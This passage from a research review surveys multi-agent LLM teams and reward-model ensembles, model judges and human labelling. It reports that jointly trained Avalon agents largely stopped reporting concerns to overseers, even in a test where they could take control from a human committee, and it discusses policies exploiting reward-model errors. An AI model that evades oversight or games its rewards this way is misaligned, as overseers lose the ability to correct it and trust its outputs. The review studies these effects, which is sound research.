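A team that meets both conditions still needs a computation budget large enough to cover its messages. Suppose a single agent's edge grows as its computation to the power 0.2, and a team's edge grows as the number of agents to the power 0.3. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, the team outperforms the single agent once the budget is about seven times the computation one agent uses to communicate. If the team's exponent is only 0.21, the budget has to be about 56 times that amount. The team's gains also level off below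 perfect accuracy when messages are unreliable.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations that followed its assumptions. They argue that Kim and colleagues' results show the same bottlenecks, but nobody measured the model's parameters in those experiments. The yes-or-no model also describes very large-scale voting better than it describes agents that each do a different part of a task.

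### Planner, executor and critic

Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving agents different roles helps when they all use the same model. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, they describe a team in which a planner sets a goal every few steps, an executor acts, and a critic steps in when progress stalls. All three used Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers automatically tuned the team's prompts and a single agent's prompt, allowing the same total number of model calls for each.

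On 134 household tasks in a text simulation, the single agent succeeded 65.7% of the time before tuning and 75.4% after. The tuned team reached 76.9%, a lead of two tasks, which could easily be chance. Despite the paper's title, the team and the single agent used equal compute only during tuning. In the final test, the team made 32.2 calls per task, 1.8 times the single agent's 18.0, and still did not establish a lead.

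Giving the team two to three times as many calls for tuning didn't help, as both systems then scored 73.9%. In a shopping simulation scored from 0 to 1, the team averaged 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, though this difference could also be due to chance.

The household test is too small to rule out a modest benefit, since the paired results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 7. Dylan and colleagues attribute all of the team's improvement to the executor, but this is doubtful because tuning only the critic's prompt also produced a score of 75.4%. More importantly, the planner and critic had no separate evidence, tools or model, so one agent should be able to replace the team under Li's conditions.

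### Sharing partial progress

Proving that a program is correct is better suited to division, because a computer can check each part. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes a program together with its proof. It splits the proof into subgoals and gives each one to a separate agent. The proof checker Lean verifies the results, so an agent can't pass a faulty proof to the others. If an agent finds that its subgoal can't be proved, the system revises the program and reuses the proofs that still apply.

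Gloeckle and colleagues compared using all the GPT-5 calls in one run with splitting them between two independent runs. For a team of agents, one run worked better up to about 1,200 calls, because the agents could build on shared progress. For an ordinary agent that repeatedly corrects its own attempt, two runs became better after only 22 calls.

Each system competed with copies of itself, so this doesn't show that the team solved more problems than the ordinary agent. The table compares them directly on two sets of programming tasks. The ordinary agent had 16 attempts of up to 32 turns each, or at most 512 turns, while the team could use 128 agents with 8 turns each, or at most 1,024.

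| Model | Verina, ordinary agent | Verina, team | Clever, ordinary agent | Clever, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |

The ordinary agent outperformed the team with three of the four models, despite having half the maximum number of turns. Sharing progress delayed the team's diminishing returns, but at these budgets it didn't make up for the team's lower starting point.

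The team's advantage may appear on longer proofs. Using Claude 4.5 Opus, the team verified Heapsort, a sorting algorithm that is hard to prove correct, with 357 subagents. The researchers had first divided the algorithm into three routines by hand and written a specification for each. With the same help, the team verified all but the hardest of the three routines in both Quicksort and Mergesort.

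## Agents trained as a group, and groups of thousands

In most of these tests, nobody had trained the models to work together. The agents relied only on prompts for instructions on when to delegate and what to pass on. Developers have begun to train models for teamwork, using the same kind of reinforcement learning that improved single models on checkable problems.

### Training only the orchestrator

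Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in early 2026, can act as an orchestrator for up to 100 subagents. Moonshot trained the orchestrator but left the subagents' parameters unchanged to avoid credit assignment, the problem of working out which agents deserve credit for a result. The Prompt Engineering Guide explains that a correct final answer doesn't mean every subagent did good work, and that such a noisy signal can make training unstable.

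The orchestrator's reward has three parts. The first is for running subagents in parallel, because the orchestrator may otherwise default to doing everything in sequence. The second is for subagents finishing their subtasks, to discourage the orchestrator from starting many idle ones. The third is for the quality of the final result.

Moonshot measures a run by its critical steps, roughly the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Suppose an orchestrator plans for 2 steps, three subagents work for 5, 8 and 20 steps, and the orchestrator combines their results in 3. That is 38 steps in total, of which 25 are critical. If the subagents took 11 steps each, the total would still be 38, but the critical steps would fall to 16. Dividing the work evenly therefore reduces critical steps and saves time, but it doesn't save computation.

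The training tasks also favoured parallel work. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot wrote tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searches across many independent sources.

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the *Kimi K2.5* model card reports 60.6% for a single agent and 78.4% for a swarm of agents. But a single agent that cleared its context when it filled up scored 74.9%, which closes four-fifths of the gap. On WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%. According to Kimi's release note, the swarm also finished tasks up to 4.5 times faster. The swarm could use many more agents, so these comparisons don't show what a single agent would achieve with the same resources.

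### One reward for the whole team

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained every agent in a team. Their model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. It plays a chief executive (CEO) and up to eight specialists that the CEO hires. All the agents use the same parameters, so a "data engineer" differs from a "quantitative analyst" only in its instructions, its tools and what it has read. The agents share files and a message board, and each can read the full record of any other agent's work.

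Training works much like GRPO, but it compares whole teams instead of single answers. Sixteen teams attempt the same task, and each team's score is the total reward its members earn before a deadline. Training makes everything a team's members wrote more likely if the team beats the average of the sixteen, and less likely if it falls short.

If a team scores 90 against an average of 50, a specialist who spent an hour on the wrong file gets as much credit as the one who solved the problem. Moonshot had wanted to avoid this kind of noise. It should average out over enough attempts, because teams that waste a specialist's time tend to score lower. Zarov and colleagues needed large batches for this, starting with 200 groups of attempts per training step and later using up to 900.

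The deadline gave teams a reason to work in parallel. It started at two hours and rose to just over five. The researchers favoured tasks with partial credit, such as the share of software tests passed, so that a team still had a score when time ran out. A team got no bonus for finishing early, but it incurred a penalty for hiring fewer specialists than its budget allowed. Training therefore pushed the CEO towards larger teams even when these did no better than smaller ones.

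Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. That average includes the model working alone, so it doesn't show how much its teamwork improved. A better test compares the trained model alone with the same model leading a team. With eight hires, the team scored higher on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and averaged 3.6 points higher across all 16. Olympiad-level proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) and professional tasks (JobBench) accounted for more than half of the total gain.

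The table includes two fairer baselines. One is a single agent that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire team. The other is eight agents that worked independently, after which the same model read their answers and chose one.

| Benchmark | One agent | Two hires | Four hires | Eight hires | One agent, as many tokens | Eight independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
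| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (web search) | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (fixing software) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

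On proofs, the eight-hire team loses nearly all of its advantage when the single agent may write as much as the team. Zarov and colleagues calculate that letting the single agent think longer recovered about four-fifths of the team's gain on the 11 benchmarks where the team had beaten it. Choosing those 11 favours the team, but across all 14 benchmarks with the extra tests, the average gain over one agent was 4.1 points for the team, 3.7 for longer thinking and 3.3 for the independent agents.

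The average therefore shows little complementarity, but results vary by task. The team beat both opponents on JobBench, where the work divides well. Independent attempts did better on web search, because one of the eight agents often found the answer and the selector could recognise it. Teams of eight brought no real gain on the three coding benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a team of two did well, but a team of eight scored below a single agent.

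Most of these gains also levelled off early. The first two hires accounted for most or all of the gain on proofs and web search, and going from four hires to eight lowered the proof score by 6 points. Even on JobBench, where every increase in team size helped, the first two hires added 9 points and the last four added 3.

Training does seem to matter for using a team at all. Zarov and colleagues put two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, into the same harness, the software that gives agents their tools and message board. With eight hires, each model scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks than it did alone in that harness. Across all 16, the average drop was 2.7 points for Nemotron 3 Super and 5.2 for Inkling Small. Nemotron 3 Super comes from the same base model as Avalon, so the difference between those two lies in later training. But Avalon had trained with this message board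 and set of tools, and the other models may have done worse simply because they had not.

Nobody has trained the same base model as a single agent on the same tasks with the same compute. About 90% of Avalon's training tokens came from teams, so a model trained only to work alone might have been a stronger baseline.

### Faster or better

The clearest benefit was speed. If a job has eight independent parts that each take an hour, one agent needs eight hours, while eight agents might need one hour plus 20 minutes to coordinate. The result arrives 6 hours and 40 minutes sooner, though it is no better and costs slightly more.

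Zarov and colleagues estimated each run's duration from its log, assuming that every agent reads 15,000 tokens a second and writes 50, and adding the time its tools took. The estimates therefore exclude delays from busy servers. On average, the eight-hire team scored about the same as the single agent that wrote as many tokens, and took about a third as long. For a proof, the team took 48 minutes and the single agent took 132. Only 26% to 50% of the tokens the team wrote were on the longest chain of steps that had to be done in order, whereas all of the single agent's were.

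The team also took less than 60% as long as the eight independent agents, because each independent agent has to do the whole task and the selector has to wait for the slowest one before reading all eight records. The independent agents and selector took 106 minutes on command-line tasks, compared with 32 for the team, although the independent agents scored higher. The team's speed advantage can disappear on short tasks. The team took under three minutes on questions in HealthBench, a medical test, but that was three times as long as one agent working normally.

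Working faster can improve quality when there is a deadline. The researchers gave a single agent and a team of up to eight hires 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to research a report, then unlimited time to write it. The team did worse than the single agent at 3 minutes, because it was still planning and hiring, but did better with more time. Both had the same amount of time for research, but the team could do far more work in it.

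The advantage was small on EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours. The teams with two and four hires overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours. On a scale from 0 to 1, they finished at 0.192 and 0.198, compared with 0.185 for the single agent and 0.181 for the team with eight hires.

### What the teams learned

Avalon's teams organised themselves differently as training went on. In software projects, the share of hires with titles such as "Lead Engineer" rose from about 1% to 11%. These engineers wrote the core of the program rather than just managing others, and the CEO followed the project mainly by reading their work. The share of opening plans that divided the program into components fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one main builder supported by testers and reviewers rose from 22% to 49%. Across all tasks, the share of teams in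 which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

Larger teams still spent more of their time on coordination, from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight. Their code output grew as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so doubling the specialists added about 33%. On open-ended projects the exponent was 0.66, or 58% more code per doubling. Neither exponent suggests increasing returns, although leaving the CEO out of the team size makes both look lower than they should, and more code isn't necessarily better code.

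Joint training also made agents less likely to report problems to people outside the team. In simulated safety tests, agents almost always refused to do harm, both early and late in training. But in a test where they could take control from a human committee, agents reported a concern to an independent inspector in every early run, and from step 100 onwards they raised one with either the inspector or the committee in at most 7% of runs. In another test, the share of runs in which agents reported a planned cyberattack fell from 77% to zero. In a third, about an unsafe product, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded it, but they haven't tested this.

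### One large team or several small ones

A developer with 100 agents can run them as 100 separate attempts, one team of 100, or several smaller teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 12 long tasks in which a program could score every attempt. Each agent had 12 hours. Team members shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles, and the model, Qwen3.8-27B, had no special training for working in teams.

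The best of ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and its average advantage across all 12 was 27%. On four tasks, the researchers also ran single teams of up to 100 agents. Scores on all four fell when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

Their explanation is that small teams score higher on average than single agents and still leave several results to choose from. On a task called Graph Node Classification, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. As in the example of people's heights, the best of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.5 above it. The best of 100 single agents should therefore score about 82, and the best of ten teams about 92. One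 big team produces only one result, so any gain has to come from a higher mean rather than from choosing the best of several.

The teams' higher mean is good evidence that sharing work helped. On the same task, the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1 on average, ten points below a team that used ten agents for the same time. Teams of ten had this advantage on eight of the 12 tasks. Doubling one agent's session from 6 to 12 hours helped far less, raising the average from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents sharing a forum for 6 hours used the same number of agent-hours and raised it by 5.4 points.

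These results are more favourable to teams than Avalon's. Every agent can use an automatic score to see which discoveries are worth copying, and a 12-hour task leaves time to build on them. The simpler forum may also have helped, since Wang and colleagues found that adding a manager made their teams worse. Wang and colleagues ran only about ten teams of ten per task, so each result for the full budget depends on the best run in a single set. Zarov and colleagues used some of the same tasks in EdgeBench but didn't run independent agents on them.

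*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) ran four agents on each of four tasks, with and without communication. Running the agents in parallel helped on three tasks, and communication helped further on some, but progress still flattened as sessions grew longer.

### From one agent to 1,024

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran up to 1,024 agents together without an orchestrator. Each agent announced which part of the job it was taking, did the work, checked it, merged it into the shared project and picked another part. The agents had six hours to rebuild an existing program by running it and observing its behaviour, without seeing its code or using the internet. Hidden tests then measured how much of the original's behaviour the copy reproduced. All the agents used GPT-5.6-sol, and the researchers tested them on the five hardest programs in a benchmark of 200.

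The paper doesn't propose a logarithmic law, and its uneven gains per doubling fit one only roughly.

| Programs | Agents | Tests passed | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 to 8 | 19.3% to 20.7% | 0.5 points |
| All five | 8 to 32 | 20.7% to 26.5% | 2.9 points |
| All five | 32 to 128 | 26.5% to 28.8% | 1.1 points |
| pandoc, a document converter | 1 to 128 | 33.9% to 50.9% | 2.4 points |
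| pandoc | 128 to 1,024 | 50.9% to 55.1% | 1.4 points |

Going from 1 agent to 8 added little, and the steepest rise came between 8 and 32. That could be the start of an S-shaped curve, like the one Qian and colleagues reported, or noise in five programs. At the top of the range, increasing the number of agents eightfold added only four points.

Zhan and colleagues gave every team six hours but did not equalize the number of tokens. Although the system started agents gradually, the team of 1,024 could work for about 800 times as many agent-hours as the single agent. The experiment shows what a developer can get by a deadline with no limit on spending, but not whether 1,024 agents would beat a few dozen separate teams or one agent that worked for several days.

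The gain in speed looks more efficient, at least early on. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check, while a team of eight didn't reach 30% until the 90-minute check. Only about 60 of the 128 agents had started by 30 minutes, so they had used at most 15 agent-hours, compared with at most 12 for the team of eight by 90 minutes.

Adding agents doesn't help if they are all waiting for the same equipment. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system in which over a thousand agent sessions queued for processors to test their ideas. The processors were only about 13% busy, because each agent kept one reserved while it did other work. After the developers fixed this and made several other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many candidates an hour on the same processors. They haven't yet tested how the results depend on the number of agents.

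### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The largest group so far worked on mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. They proved that a fluid that starts out smooth, with a smooth force acting on it, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once.

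OpenAI divided the agents into groups of different sizes. Agents could send messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The researchers asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. They also set easier problems, including a similar question about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents answered in about 50 hours.

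After that success, the researchers moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result as a starting point. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, they also switched to a version of the model that had been trained further. The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

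Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or about one message per 48,000 tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

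The proof shows that a very large group of agents can solve a famous problem, but not that the group achieved more than its members could have separately. Zarov and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't try a single-agent run. The model was also new, and OpenAI describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The researchers' decisions and the earlier result on fluids without viscosity contributed too, and Scientific American reports that the proof used an approach Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed. One success at one scale can't show how much each of these factors mattered, or whether 1,000 agents would have been enough.

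At the 50 tokens a second that Zarov and colleagues assume, a single agent would take about 82 years to write the group's 130 billion tokens. The agents therefore had to work in parallel to produce that many in four days, but they may not have needed to communicate. A practical test would be to give the same model, prompts and token budget to 10,000 agents that can't exchange messages, or to 100 separate groups of 100, and use Lean to check any proofs they produce.

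## Using several models to supply or check feedback

When no program can check an answer, training often relies on a reward model alone, and the policy learns to exploit that model's errors. Several reward models may be harder to exploit than one, because the others may not overrate an answer that one overrates. Developers also use several models to replace human labelers or help them judge answers.

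### Ensembles of reward models

Developers build an ensemble by training several reward models on the same comparisons while varying an incidental detail, such as the order of the data or the random starting values of the last layer. Each model scores every answer, and developers combine the scores into one reward, usually by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty is often the variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean) multiplied by a constant λ.

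In this invented example, five reward models score three answers, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Bad, fools one model | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 5.0 | 1.20 | 0.1 | −0.61 |
| Bad, fools all five | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The fifth model alone scores the second answer 4.2 points above the first. Taking the mean cuts that lead to 0.2 points. The minimum and the penalty both put the first answer, which is sound, ahead. None of these rules helps with the third answer, because all five models overrate it.

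Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one formula,

reward = −β · ln(average of e^(−*r*/β)),

where the average runs over the members' scores *r*, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the minimum. The variance penalty is an approximation, with λ equal to 1/(2β). With β at 1, the full formula gives the second answer 0.46, still well below the sound answer's 0.99. The approximation gives it −0.61, which is lower than any member's score, so it punishes a single outlier very heavily.

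The main experiments date from 2023 and early 2024. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) used the same artificial setting as Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model takes the place of people. This large model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in one version the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then used ensembles of five small reward models to choose among up to 12,500 answers per prompt.

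This best-of-*n* sampling showed no overoptimisation with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final true score by up to about 30% with clean labels and by 70% or slightly more with noisy ones. The gain with noisy labels is probably so large because the comparison comes at the end of the search, when the single models' true scores had already fallen from their peak. A developer who stopped the search earlier would have gained less from an ensemble.

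In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. The gains from enlarging the ensemble shrank quickly, with a fourth member helping noticeably but a fifth usually adding little.

### Errors that every member shares

Google researchers got less encouraging results with real human preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model, each with a different random start and a different sample of text. They fine-tuned each copy into five reward models, which let them compare ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining with ensembles whose members didn't.

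On Reddit summaries, best-of-*n* sampling with one reward model beat the starting model 85.3% of the time. Using five reward models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and using five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the smaller reward models' errors, but a separate language model also favoured the ensembles.

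Pretraining matters more than fine-tuning because the comparisons used for fine-tuning cover only a small part of what a policy might write. All the reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On unfamiliar answers, their scores depend on the features of text they learned to represent in pretraining, so reward models built from the same pretrained model tend to make the same mistakes. When one reward model picked the best of 16 answers, a reward model with different pretraining picked a different answer more than half the time.

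Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. In the human preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of answers contained lists, and labelers did not prefer them to other answers. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained lists. Training with an ensemble also doubled the length of summaries. When the reward measured factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

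Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this limit by dividing each member's error into a part that all members share, with variance *s*, and a part of its own, with variance *u*. If the parts are independent, the error in the mean of *J* scores has variance

*s* + *u*/*J*.

Suppose *s* is 0.4 and *u* is 0.6. One reward model then has an error variance of 1, an ensemble of five has 0.52, and an ensemble of 100 has 0.41. The ensemble of five therefore reduces error variance as much as 1.9 independent models would, and adding more members can never raise that number above 2.5.

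Optimisation then favours answers whose scores are too high because of the remaining error. If errors are normally distributed with variance *v*, the top score among *K* answers overstates that answer's quality by at most √(2*v* ln *K*) on average. With 1,000 answers, that limit is 3.7 points for one reward model, 2.7 for five and 2.4 for 100.

Disagreement between models can't reveal the errors they share. If every model overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were one point better. Only outside evidence, such as human judgements or an automatic check, can distinguish the two cases.

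### Averaging reward models into one

An ensemble of six reward models needs six times the memory and computation of a single model for every score. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the members' parameters into one model. Developers still have to fine-tune all six, but then they store and run only the averaged model.

Ramé and colleagues show that, in a simplified network, averaging the models' parameters also suppresses the quirks of individual training runs. If a share *p* of the runs learns to use some feature of the text, averaging the models' scores, as an ensemble does, gives that feature weight *p*, while averaging their parameters gives it *p*². A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore keeps a weight of 0.81, while one that 20% learn drops to 0.04. This may explain why the averaged model memorised fewer wrong labels than an ensemble did when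 the researchers corrupted a quarter of the training data. Averaging parameters does not reduce a bias that every run learns, because *p* is then 1.

A policy trained with an averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The same language model supplied the training labels and judged the comparisons, so the test couldn't expose that model's biases. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed overoptimisation but didn't raise peak performance. The method also requires reward models that share the same pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found limits an ensemble's variety.

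Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs in which the members share most of their network and differ only in the last layer or in small sets of added parameters. In one comparison it cites, the added parameters protected better against reward hacking than separate last layers did, perhaps because they let the members differ more.

### Labels written by models

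All these reward models can learn from comparisons made by a model instead of a person. Researchers call the general method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in late 2022. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten answers. A model then uses the principles to choose the better answer in each pair, and its choices train a reward model for harmlessness. In the original version, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

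Early results suggested that model labels could replace human ones with little loss of quality. Ramé and colleagues cite work in which RLAIF performed about as well as RLHF, although they warn that the labels can change with the wording of the prompt.

How often model judges agree with trusted labels varies widely between datasets. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. On average, the three models agreed with the reference choice 92% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, but only 71% of the time on a set of preferences about safety. Five small open models averaged 66% and 65% on the same two datasets, respectively. A stronger judge therefore improves agreement much more on some comparisons than on others.

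Model judges are known to favour text like their own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found this bias in all four model families it tested, and linked much of it to the probability the judge assigns to the text. A policy trained on a judge's labels could learn the judge's style along with its standards.

### Panels of judges

A panel of different models should cancel biases of this kind if the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli took the majority label from 100 people as the right answer to each question.

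| Dataset | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Independent votes the panel is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation fits better) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 2.5 |

The last column uses the same arithmetic as the reward model example. On MNLI, independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94% by voting. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The comparison slightly favors the best judge, because Kohli identified it from the same questions. People also disagree on many of these questions, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. Still, the corresponding figure for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so their errors overlapped less.

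Stronger judges still share errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the three leading models came from different companies but were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Pairs from different companies shared errors about as often as pairs from the same one. More independent votes also help only if the judges are accurate enough. Adding weaker open models to a larger group of leading ones raised the panel's worth to 3.8 independent votes on RewardBench, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On the safety preferences, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

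Other studies found much the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 or more in juries made of repeated samples from one Qwen3 model, and mixing model families did not by itself make errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on medical answers that a separate evaluator had confidently misjudged. The models repeated the evaluator's mistake in 32 of 36 verdicts, while chance would predict ten.

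This matters for training because developers often keep a comparison only when most of the judges agree. Agreement helps, but on MNLI about one in eleven unanimous verdicts was wrong. Only the mistakes that judges share pass this filter, and those are also the ones a policy can exploit most reliably.

### Helping people judge

A model can help human labelers by pointing out faults for them to check. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 and 2024 that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and bugs in code. Critiques from several models can be pooled, since a person can verify each one separately. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), several models together caught 83.3% of the errors deliberately inserted into scientific papers, while the best single model caught 71.6%. The combined figure counts an error as caught if any model flagged it, and doesn't account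 for false alarms or the extra cost. People made 80% of the comments about a paper's novelty or overall argument, so the models weren't a substitute for human reviewers.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who sees a persuasive explanation may defer to the model instead of thinking for themselves, which removes the benefit of having a person involved.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found signs of this, though with kinds of help other than critiques. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Without help, the majority of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Their errors only partly overlapped, so a perfect choice between their two answers on each question would have been right 78.0%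 of the time. People's errors also correlated less with a model's (0.41) than two models' errors did with each other (0.60).

The researchers then either showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, or had Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answer most of them.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidates: overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Three candidates: accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
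| Smaller questions: overall accuracy | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Smaller questions: accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because people also did better where the model was right. But those gains don't help much if a developer already has the model's answer. With the three candidates, the best possible combination of people and Sonnet falls from 78.0% to about 72%. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove the help caused the change. They cite earlier work in which people relied on a model more sensibly when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict.

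Combining the finished answers didn't work either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for choosing between the person's answer and the model's, mostly based on how confident each was. Even when they picked the best rule for each set-up after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

### What a human label is worth

Ensembles and averaged reward models mainly reduce noise rather than multiply the value of each human label. They learn from the same comparisons as a single reward model, so they can reduce the effect of random variation in training, but they can't correct a preference that the labelers shared.

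Model judges can be more useful when the aim is to measure quality. Suppose a model judge prefers assistant A to assistant B on 70% of 100,000 prompts, and people label 500 of them. On those 500, the judge prefers A 72% of the time and people prefer it 66% of the time. Subtracting this six-point error from 70% gives an estimate that people would prefer A on 64% of all the prompts. The human labels are needed only to estimate the judge's average error, which takes fewer labels if the judge is usually right. With unlimited model judgements, the best version of this method reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, so a correlation of 0.6 means 36% fewer labels.

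Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a model judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed to evaluate a model at least as capable as itself. A stronger judge could save more labels, but developers of the most capable models don't have one. The proof concerns measurement, and nobody has established a similar limit for training.

For training, developers use human labels to guide many more model labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a system finds human-labelled comparisons similar to each new one and shows them to a group of models as worked examples. Each model answers several times, and the system combines the answers first within each model and then across models. This produces far more labels than people could, but any error the models share enters the new labels.

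Another approach is to send people only the comparisons where their judgement adds most. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a system that predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and model labels, then picks a mixture. The experiments tested reward models and best-of-*n* sampling but did not train a policy. The largest reported gain is still the tenfold saving in Google DeepMind's experiment on choosing comparisons, which used a reward model to simulate human judgements.

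Human labels may be most valuable for finding the errors that models share, since the models' own scores can't reveal them. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate these errors and choose a voting rule. When they tested this on eight datasets of factual claims, with 100 human-labelled examples each, the resulting rule was an ordinary majority vote every time.
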